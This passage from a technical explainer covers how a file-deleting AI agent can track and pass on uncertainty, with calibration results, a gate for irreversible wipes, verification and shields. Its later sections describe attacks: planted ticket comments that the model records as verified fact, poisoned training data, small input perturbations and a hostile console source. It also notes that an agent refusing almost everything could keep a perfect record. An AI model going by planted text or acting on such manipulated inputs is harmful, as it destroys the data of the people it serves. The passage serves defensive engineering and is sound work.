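| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having the agent think again. Carrying confidence forward added only about two points on its own, though it improved calibration. With memory alone, the expected calibration error on ALFWorld fell from 0.255 to 0.104 when the confidence of the least confident step was used for the whole run.

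Thinking again can also make the agent more confident in a mistake. It often raised confidence more in runs that eventually failed than in runs that succeeded, which Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation". They state that the method corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures match the overall gain of 10.7 points only if both are percentages of all tasks, in which case the method caused about one new failure for every four it corrected.

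The drive agent can avoid this problem by raising its confidence in a fact only after a new observation. Rereading a screenshot may correct a misreading, but reasoning about a green tick can't establish that the archive opens. The software can enforce this rule by rejecting any increase in confidence that doesn't refer to a new reading.

### Passing on the alternatives

If an agent passes on only a confidence of 0.90 for "backed up", a later component can't determine how the other 0.10 is divided. Suppose 0.06 is for an unreadable copy and 0.04 is for no copy. The agent then finds a log entry showing that the backup job finished. That entry is about equally likely whether the copy is good or unreadable, and very unlikely if there is no copy. Later, a test restore fails.

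| Evidence so far | Good copy | Unreadable copy | No copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Log entry: job finished | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Failed test restore | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The likelihoods are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.01 for the log entry, and 0.01, 0.95 and 1 for the failed restore. The log entry almost rules out one alternative but is no evidence against the other. An agent that had stored only 0.90 could not represent this difference.

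LProp, published in November 2026, hands over such a list. Each entry has a possible answer, its current weight and a set of numbers taken from the model's *hidden states*, the internal values it computes while processing text. These numbers are meant to preserve how the earlier evidence supported that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights:

new weight of i ∝ [(1 − α) × old weight + α × weight from new evidence alone] × exp(ρ_i)

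Here α determines how far the new evidence replaces the old, and ρ_i is a correction for answer i. If α is zero, the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(ρ_i) in place of the likelihood. But the network learns ρ_i from examples, and nothing guarantees that exp(ρ_i) equals the true likelihood.

An earlier experiment by the same group prompted the use of hidden states. In the *Confidence Laundering* paper, a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each HotpotQA question several times. Its hidden states were a better predictor of how much its answers would vary than the answer itself, a single score or a written description of the uncertainty. Variation isn't the same as error, which the *LProp* tests measure directly.

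For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers cut each passage into three. One component read the first part and handed over its uncertainty. A second component then received the other two parts one after the other, without ever seeing the first. The results for 1,000 questions with Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | Correct answers | AUROC | Correct among the most confident half |
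|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | 76.3% | 0.590 | 83.4% |
| UProp | 78.7% | 0.558 | 80.8% |
| AUQ | 74.8% | 0.704 | 84.9% |
| LProp | 83.1% | 0.796 | 94.6% |

LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of two models and four sets of questions. It also processed an average of 61% less text than AUQ and 71% less than UProp, because it doesn't require extra verbal reasoning or repeated runs.

LProp had one advantage in this comparison: its network trained on 4,096 BoolQ questions with known answers, while AUQ needs no training. Those labels account for part of the gap. Other experiments in the paper address this by comparing versions of the method with the same underlying model. The full method corrected more wrong answers than versions that passed on only probabilities or a short text summary.

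Even so, 5.4% of the answers in LProp's most confident half were wrong, slightly more than the 4.8% the drive's payoffs allow. With the same model, the corresponding error rate was 1.9% for mathematics questions and 34% for HotpotQA.

Shi and colleagues also acknowledge several practical limits. The list of answers is fixed at the first handoff, so the agent can't recover a right answer that was missing from it, although an "other" entry can hold leftover weight. The method needs access to hidden states, which rules out models available only through a text interface. An engineer may have to retrain it after changing the model. The two models tested had 7 and 8 billion parameters. Every task was a question with a known answer, and none involved taking an action, whether reversible or irreversible.

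### How well confidence predicts failure

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. For comparison, they built a forecast that used only the number of steps taken so far. The table shows the stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The last two columns show how well each forecast separated successful from failed runs.

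| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 | above 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, when a wipe would typically happen. Gemini, the strongest model, succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions but was worse calibrated, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 readings. In the household tasks, counting steps predicted failure much better than asking the agent did, because failing runs tend to continue to the 50-step limit. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance.

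Recalibration didn't solve this. It reduced Llama's calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by replacing every forecast with almost the same number, 0.11.

These results seem to conflict with the AUQ paper, in which even the ordinary agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 on ALFWorld. However, the two studies used different models and measured confidence at different points in the run. The 0.913 is for confidence at the last step, when an agent can often see whether it has finished the chore. Lin and colleagues combined forecasts from the whole run, which is closer to what a decision before a wipe requires.

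ALFWorld has a built-in planner that calculates how many steps remain, so Lin and colleagues also found each run's first error, meaning the first step that took the agent further from its goal. On average, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models had a stated confidence of about 0.85 in that step. For Qwen, this was higher than its average over the first ten steps, which can't have exceeded 0.78.

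In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent got back to where it had been before the error. But only 8% to 10% of the runs with an error succeeded, because repairing the damage used up the remaining steps. The errors occurred in a simulated kitchen, where an agent can usually put a misplaced cup back.

The same experiments show how far errors at different steps depend on each other. Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between getting one step right and having got all the earlier ones right, comparing repeated attempts at the same task so that differences in difficulty wouldn't distort the result. The answer depended on what counted as a right step:

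| Definition of a right step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't move away from the goal | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Is an action the environment allows | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Moves closer to the goal | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Under the most lenient definition, multiplying Qwen's success rates for the first 20 steps gave a 0.49 probability that all 20 were right, but the actual share was 0.62. Assuming independence therefore gave a cautious estimate, as it does for the three conditions of a wipe when their errors tend to occur together.

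Multiplying the agent's *stated* confidences increased calibration error from between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for chains of four unrelated questions. In the one setting where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers had about ten times the effect of the correlation. An engineer should therefore correct the individual confidences before modeling how they depend on one another.

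Lin and colleagues did not test SAUP, UProp, AUQ or LProp, so their results apply to stated confidence and to simple products of it.

### A record for each fact

The drive agent needs to store the uncertainty about a fact outside the model's text. It can do this in a *fact record*, a structured entry that later components consult instead of the model's sentence about the fact. The record links to the readings behind the fact, so it doesn't have to repeat their calibration details.

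| Entry | Drive 7's backup | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Another copy contains all the data on drive 7 and can be restored | Separates doubt about the data from doubt about the screen |
| Origin | Inferred from the console's "OK" | Distinguishes observations, inferences and assumptions |
| Alternatives | Good copy 0.90, unreadable copy 0.06, no copy 0.04 | Lets new evidence rule out one alternative and leave the others |
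| Evidence | Screenshot 4812, screen reader 3.1 | Shows when two facts share a source |
| Time | Captured 10:15, console refreshed 10:02 | Lets software discount old facts |
| Permitted use | Choosing which drives to check | Prevents a ranking score from becoming permission to wipe |

The statement and permitted use come from Xia and colleagues' survey, which describes an uncertainty signal partly by what it is about and which decision it serves. The alternatives follow LProp but are written as readable text, so any model can use them.

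The program that runs the tools should fill in the source and time. If the model writes these entries itself, it can label a guess as an observation. The model should be able to add only inferences and assumptions, each with a link to the records it relied on. When the agent shortens its context to save space, the summary can drop the details as long as it keeps the link. (If an attacker plants a false screenshot, the record will describe its origin accurately and still be wrong about the drive.)

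The time entry lets the agent correct for the age of an observation. Suppose an idle drive receives new work every ten hours on average, at random times. If we ignore busy drives that have finished in the meantime, a probability of 0.95 for "idle" falls to 0.93 after 13 minutes and to 0.52 after six hours. With the other two facts unchanged, the probability that a wipe is permissible after six hours is 0.43. The sentence "drive 7 is idle" in a memory file would stay the same over those six hours.

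For the same reason, the software should use the current records each time to determine whether drive 7 may be wiped. The agent shouldn't store the answer as a fact.

This design is an inference from separate results. The AUQ experiments support keeping confidence and reasons in memory, and the LProp experiments support passing on alternatives. Lin and colleagues discuss a proposal for agents in which every component passes on a full probability distribution, but none of the systems in their core collection of 120 papers does this.

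### What a model's numbers lack

A fact record can feed Bayes' rule, Dempster-Shafer theory or a probabilistic logic program. Each needs something that a language model's confidence doesn't provide.

Updating with Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio, but a model's stated confidence of 0.90 is closer to a posterior. It may reflect everything in the context, including notes from an earlier reading of the same screen. Multiplying several such numbers would then count the same evidence more than once. The engineer can instead treat the model as a sensor and its stated confidence as the sensor's output.

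The calibration data give the same likelihood ratio as before, 2.25, for the screen reader's readings near 0.90. This ratio stays valid only if the agent gives the model each screenshot in a fresh context, with the same prompt and model version as in the calibration.

Dempster-Shafer theory requires masses on sets and distinct sources. The score for "cannot tell" can serve as the mass on the whole set of possibilities only if tests show that it rises when the image gets worse, because models often give confident answers about unreadable images. In the original reading that score was 0.03, which would give "backed up" a belief of 0.90 and a plausibility of 0.93. Two prompts to one model aren't distinct sources either. Xia and colleagues note that intervals and sets are also harder to pass between components than single scores, because every receiving component must be able to interpret them.

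A probabilistic logic program needs a calibrated probability for each fact and a description of how the facts depend on one another. Three confidences reported from one screenshot don't include that description, but the evidence entries help. Suppose they show that "idle" and "backed up" come from the same console, and that the 5% doubt about "idle" is entirely about whether the console is showing the right drive. If it is showing the wrong one, neither fact holds. The probability that both facts are true is then 0.90 instead of 0.855, and the probability that a wipe is permissible rises from 0.787 to 0.83. Someone also has to translate the model's sentences into fixed statements such as backed_up(drive7), which can introduce object drift.

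For the drive agent, the most practical arrangement is to combine readings of each fact using measured likelihood ratios, then pass the results to a logic program containing the operator's rule. Belief functions are worth the extra work if the sources report sets, such as "not production". The mathematics of all three methods applies to language models as to any other source of readings, but whether the resulting probabilities are accurate enough to justify deleting data remains untested.

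### A check before the irreversible call

The record improves the numbers, but the wipe tool can still receive a call that ignores them. The last safeguard is therefore a *gate*, an ordinary program between the model and the tool that the model can't bypass. For a wipe, it would work as follows:

1. Treat the call as irreversible unless a reviewed list classifies it otherwise.
2. Read the serial number of the drive that the call would erase, and compare it with the serial number in the fact records.
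3. Check the conditions again at their most direct sources: a file listing for the contents, a test restore for the backup and the machine's own process list for activity. The process list comes last, after the gate has locked the drive against new work.
4. Calculate the probability that the wipe is permissible and compare it with the threshold of 0.952. If it is too low, refuse and return the name of the least certain fact.
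5. After the wipe, read the drive's status and record that result. The absence of an error message doesn't count as success.

In the four-handoff example, the test restore would catch the one case in ten where the backup is bad. If the restore works and no process is running, the "scratch" label still has only a 0.92 probability of being correct, so the gate would stay closed until the agent also checks the contents.

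The gate depends on the type of action, whatever the model's confidence. Lin and colleagues explain why this matters with two equally probable mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but one that emails the wrong person can't recall the message. The first errors in the household tasks are another reason to gate by action type. An agent that is about 85% confident in the step that ruins its run will often not ask for a check.

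## Testing the whole pipeline, including under attack

The wipe gate could approve bad wipes even if every component passed its own tests. According to the University of York's *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems*, neither software verification nor neural-network verification can guarantee the safety of a whole system that relies on a network for perception. Marra and colleagues say that determining when guarantees for individual components extend to the complete system is an open research problem.

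### Calibrated readings, miscalibrated wipes

Suppose 1,000 drives each have a reading of 0.98 for "backed up", and 980 of them have a good backup. The readings are perfectly calibrated overall, but the 20 errors may be concentrated among the scratch drives, because companies often leave temporary files out of their backups.

| Drives with a reading of 0.98 | Number | With a good backup | Share |
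|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 900 | 895 | 99.4% |
| Scratch | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The agent may wipe only scratch drives, but when it gets a reading of 0.98 that a drive is scratch, the reading is correct only 85% of the time. Even if the other two facts it relies on were always right, the agent would put the probability that each of these wipes is permissible at 0.98. That is above the threshold of 0.952, so it would go ahead, and 15% of these wipes would destroy data that has no backup.

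To catch this, the engineer has to measure calibration on the conclusion "may wipe" and again on the wipes the agent attempts. A dummy wipe tool that records each call and changes nothing lets someone inspect the drive after each attempt, whereas a real wipe may make it impossible to find out what the drive held. The engineer should also inspect a random sample of refusals, because an agent that refuses almost everything can have a perfect record on the few wipes it attempts.

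### How many trials a rare error needs

If each wipe has a probability p of being wrong, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs enough trials to make that chance at most 5% when p is 0.001:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

This requires 2,995 trials without a failure. For a small failure rate p, the number needed is about 3/p. If any failures occur, the test has to be longer.

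| Failures | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

The engineer has to fix the number of trials in advance, since extending the test after each failure would give a bad agent extra chances to pass. A good agent can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials.

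Given the drive's payoffs, the tolerable error rate is 4.8%, and 62 trials without a failure are enough. If the loss from a wrong wipe were roughly 1,000 times the gain from a correct one, the engineer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 screenshots come from only 30 drives, and each drive's screenshots are all right or all wrong together, the test amounts to 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the error rate is below 9.5%.

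Testing components separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole pipeline. Suppose a wrong wipe requires both a false "backed up" reading and a test restore that misses the problem. If these errors are independent, showing that each has a rate below 3.16% is enough, because 0.0316² is just under 0.001. That takes 115 trials of each component without a failure, or 230 in total. But the separate tests can't show that the errors are independent.

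### From a confusion matrix to the chance of a bad outcome

*Probabilistic model checking* also calculates a system's behavior from measurements of its parts. It can start from a *confusion matrix*, which records how often a perception model gives each label for each true state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) turns this matrix into a *Markov chain*, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. For each state and each possible label, a program looks up what the controller would do next and adds the label's probability to the resulting transition. A model checker then calculates the probability that the chain meets a requirement such as "always stop before a pedestrian".

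In their example, a car approaches a sidewalk. If a pedestrian is there, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with a probability of 10/15, "other object" with 2/15 and "empty" with 3/15. The car slows down after either of the first two labels and speeds up after "empty". If it starts at top speed, it has to slow down nine times in a row and then get the label exactly right, so the probability of a correct stop is

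(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

(The paper prints 0.895.) With a classifier that is right two-thirds of the time, the car therefore stops correctly only 9% of the time. Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of pedestrians it labels correctly. Higher recall made the required stops more likely, but it also caused more stops when nobody was there, which the specification forbids. Maximizing recall or precision alone could not satisfy all the requirements.

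*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the approach to a taxiing aircraft, with confusion matrices estimated from 11,108 samples. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses Markov models to design the controller instead of checking an existing one. Its method, DeepDECS, combines this design step with verification of the neural network.

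### A drive with two states

Suppose a drive is either idle or busy, and the screen reader labels it correctly 90% of the time in both cases. The agent checks every five minutes and wipes the drive after two "idle" readings in a row. For a busy drive, the Markov chain has three states: no consecutive "idle" readings, one "idle" reading, and wiped. Until the drive is wiped, each check moves the chain one state closer to "wiped" with probability 0.10 and returns it to the first state with probability 0.90. Once the chain reaches "wiped", it stays there.

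Any given pair of readings has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, but the agent looks 12 times an hour, so the probability that it wipes the busy drive within an hour is 9.7%.

That figure is right only if the 0.10 is exact. If the 0.10 comes from 10 errors in 100 checks, the standard 95% confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson) runs from 0.049 to 0.176, and the probability of a wipe within the hour could be anywhere from 2.5% to 26%.

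Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build such intervals into the model checker. They tested the method on a simulated car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into ranges, calculated an interval for the detection rate in each, and widened it to allow for changes in detection within that range. The car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs. Models with the widened intervals always contained the true safety rate, and models with single estimates never did, however wide the distance ranges were. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because it assumes that a fitted curve captures how detection changes with distance, and the interval formula treats images as independent, although about 360 came from each data-collection run.

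### Errors that persist

Badithela and colleagues sample errors independently at each step, which makes long runs of errors look very unlikely. Real errors often persist because their causes do, such as a stale console or bad lighting. Suppose the screen reader still mislabels a busy drive 10% of the time overall, but after one wrong reading the next has an 80% chance of being wrong. The confusion matrix is unchanged, but the probability of wiping the busy drive within an hour is very different.

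| "Idle" readings required in a row | New error at each look | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.8% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 17.5% |

Requiring three readings instead of one almost eliminates the risk when errors are independent, but cuts it by less than half when they are persistent. In the persistent case, the ordinary model understates the risk by a factor of 19.

The engineer can check whether errors persist by counting how often one wrong reading follows another, and can then add "the last reading was wrong" to the chain's state. Alternatively, the engineer can model the cause of the errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate perception model for each environmental condition. For the drive, this could mean one confusion matrix for a fresh console and another for a stale one.

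### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The calculations so far assume that nobody is choosing the inputs to cause errors. If the cut-off is 0.90 and drive 7's backup has a reading of 0.899, a change to the screenshot too small for a person to notice may raise the reading to 0.901. The pipeline then treats the backup as a fact.

Passing on the probability limits the damage from such a small shift. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied systems in which a network predicts several attributes and a probabilistic model combines them into a class. They proved that, if the attributes are independent given the image, an attack can shift the class probabilities by no more than the sum of its shifts to the attribute probabilities. If an attack raises each of drive 7's three readings by 0.05, the probability of a permissible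 wipe can therefore rise by at most 0.15. It actually rises by 0.135, from 0.787 to 0.922.

This bound is of little use when the readings can shift a lot. In Chen and Zhao's experiments, strong attacks reduced accuracy on the targeted attribute to almost zero. On traffic signs, attacking one attribute also reduced accuracy on others, because the network had learned to use features such as shape to recognize color. Training on deliberately altered images reduced this effect.

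Chen and Zhao's defense groups each class with nearby combinations of attributes, so that one wrong attribute doesn't change the answer. On sums of five digits, it kept accuracy above 80% under an attack that cut the ordinary version's below 40%. But they restricted the data so that any two classes differed in at least five attributes. A permissible wipe and an impermissible one can differ in a single fact, so the defense would lack the redundancy it relies on.

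Calibration on ordinary data doesn't protect against an attacker either, because it describes an average over inputs that nobody selected. A calibrated agent is normally wrong on 1% of the readings it gives 0.99 confidence, but an attacker who finds one input that causes such an error may be able to use it every time. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* that robustness to natural noise doesn't imply robustness to an adversary.

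Some attacks corrupt part of a network's training data so that the trained network misbehaves when a chosen pattern appears. Across eight such attack settings and four tasks, DeepProbLog was more robust on average than ordinary networks. Its rules prevented results that contradicted them, but offered little protection when any wrong answer would satisfy the attacker. For the drive agent, false readings of "scratch", "idle" and "backed up" are consistent with the rules and lead it to wipe the drive.

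### Planted text

An attacker can also supply false information without causing a perception error. Suppose someone comments on a cleanup ticket that drive 7's backup passed a test this morning. The language model reads the comment correctly and writes "Drive 7's backup is verified" into its memory. Only a fact record would show that this entry was not based on a test restore.

A comment saying that a drive is backed up is evidence only that somebody wrote it. Its likelihood ratio depends on who can post comments and why they would. If anyone can post, and a person who wants the drive wiped would post the same sentence whether or not it was true, the ratio is close to 1. Software outside the model should therefore keep a list of which sources can establish each fact, and text in a document should not be able to change that list. For "backed up", the list might contain only the test-restore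 program.

### One hostile source

Suppose the disk monitor and the process list each give drive 7 a 0.10 probability of being idle. An attacker controls the console, which gives "idle" a probability of 0.999. If idle and busy were equally likely beforehand and the agent treats the sources as independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of

1/9 × 1/9 × 999 = 12.3

The probability of "idle" is therefore 0.925, so the hostile source outweighs two honest ones just by reporting extreme confidence.

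The engineer can limit this by allowing a 5% chance that an attacker controls the console and makes it report "idle" in every case. The console's likelihood ratio becomes

(0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05) = 19.6

The likelihood ratio for the console's report can't exceed 20, whatever confidence the console reports, and the probability of "idle" falls to 0.19. Discounting the console with a reliability of 0.95 has a similar effect in Dempster-Shafer theory. The table assumes that each honest source puts a mass of 0.9 on "busy" and the console puts 0.999 on "idle", with the rest left to ignorance.

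| Method | Support for "idle", console trusted | With the 5% allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.925 | 0.19 |
| Dempster's rule (belief) | 0.909 | 0.16 |
| Yager's rule (belief) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Logic program, any source is enough | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Logic program, every source must agree | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the allowance, Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule are about equally vulnerable. Dempster's rule also produces a conflict of 0.989, which would alert software that checks for it. A Bayesian program can make the same check on the likelihood ratios.

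Logic programs can do much worse or much better, depending on the rules. If each source has its own rule, any one of them can establish the fact. If a single rule requires all three to agree, a hostile source can block a wipe but can't force one, which is the right priority when a wipe can wait. But when all three are honest and each gives "idle" a probability of 0.90, the strict rule yields only 0.73, while Bayes' rule yields 0.999 if their errors are independent.

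The engineer can't estimate the 5% from calibration data collected in normal operation, because that data may contain no attacks. The engineer has to estimate it from who can alter the console and what they would gain. An attacker who controls a source that several readings share controls all of those readings, so counting how many models agree doesn't protect against the attack.

### Verifying a network together with its rules

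A program can sometimes prove that no attack limited to small changes in the input will succeed. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) joins a neural network to the compiled circuit of a logic program and verifies both together. The verifier starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates lower and upper limits for every number computed from the pixels.

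Suppose that, for all changes up to some size, drive 7's readings stay between 0.90 and 0.94 for "scratch", 0.93 and 0.97 for "idle", and 0.85 and 0.95 for "backed up". The probability of a permissible wipe then stays between 0.71 and 0.87. This is always below 0.952, so no change up to that size can trigger the wipe.

The limits can be wider than necessary if a number appears more than once in the circuit. Suppose the probability p of a copy on tape lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the probability of a copy in the cloud is 0.5. The circuit calculates p + (1 − p) × 0.5. Treating p and 1 − p separately gives a range of 0.75 to 1.05, while the true range is 0.85 to 0.95. Finding the exact limits may require checking all 2ⁿ combinations of lowest and highest values for n facts. Manginas and colleagues proved that the exact problem is at least NP-hard even after the rules have been converted into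 a circuit.

For sums of five handwritten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, the fast method proved 76.7% of cases robust, while a version that calculates exact limits through the rules proved 78.3%. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact version didn't finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours. Marabou, an established exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image on the digit network alone.

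The team also tested two six-layer networks on dashboard-camera images of 240 by 320 pixels. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and the other chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required the system to brake for a red light or a car in front, and to choose exactly one of the two actions. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Images proved robust |
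|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so these proofs cover only tiny changes. Failing to prove robustness doesn't mean an attack exists, since the limits are loose. A successful proof here shows only that the two networks' outputs remain consistent with the rules. If a change made one network miss a red light and the other accelerate, the outputs would still satisfy both rules.

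### Shields

The usual shield rejects any action that breaks a rule, and the agent then proposes another. The shield needs yes-or-no facts, so an attacker who can make a busy drive look idle can cause the shield to allow a wipe.

A *probabilistic logic shield* uses the probabilities instead. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply the agent's original probability of choosing each action, π(a), by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescale:

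π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / Σ_b π(b) × P(safe | b)

They proved that the new probabilities are always at least as safe as the original ones, according to the shield's own model. But they can still be far from safe. Suppose the agent has a 0.6 probability of wiping drive 7, 0.3 of checking again and 0.1 of leaving it alone. If the wipe has a 0.787 probability of being permissible and the other actions are always safe, the shield lowers the probability of a wipe only to 0.54, so the agent still needs a threshold before it takes an irreversible action.

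Yang and colleagues trained agents in three simple games, using sensors that were more than 99% accurate. Agents with the probabilistic shield broke the safety rules 24.5% less often during training than agents with a rejecting shield, which had to round every reading to 0 or 1. They conclude that rounding is harmful even with such accurate sensors. However, the gap was 25.7% with perfect sensors, which leave no uncertainty to round away. Most of the advantage may therefore come from the probabilistic shield penalizing unsafe choices during learning.

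In the car-racing game, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors showed where the grass was but not how momentum would carry the car onto it. A shield can therefore fail because its facts are incomplete, even if they are all true.

Looking further ahead reduced violations, but computation grew quickly. In a game with moving ghosts, a shield that considered three steps instead of one reduced the normalized violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, but evaluating its circuit took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.01. A four-step version took 27 seconds, and the paper reports no safety result for it.

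Some limits don't depend on perception. If the wipe tool counts its own calls and allows only one wipe a day, false readings can't raise that limit. An attacker could still get one drive wiped a day, but not every drive in the rack overnight.
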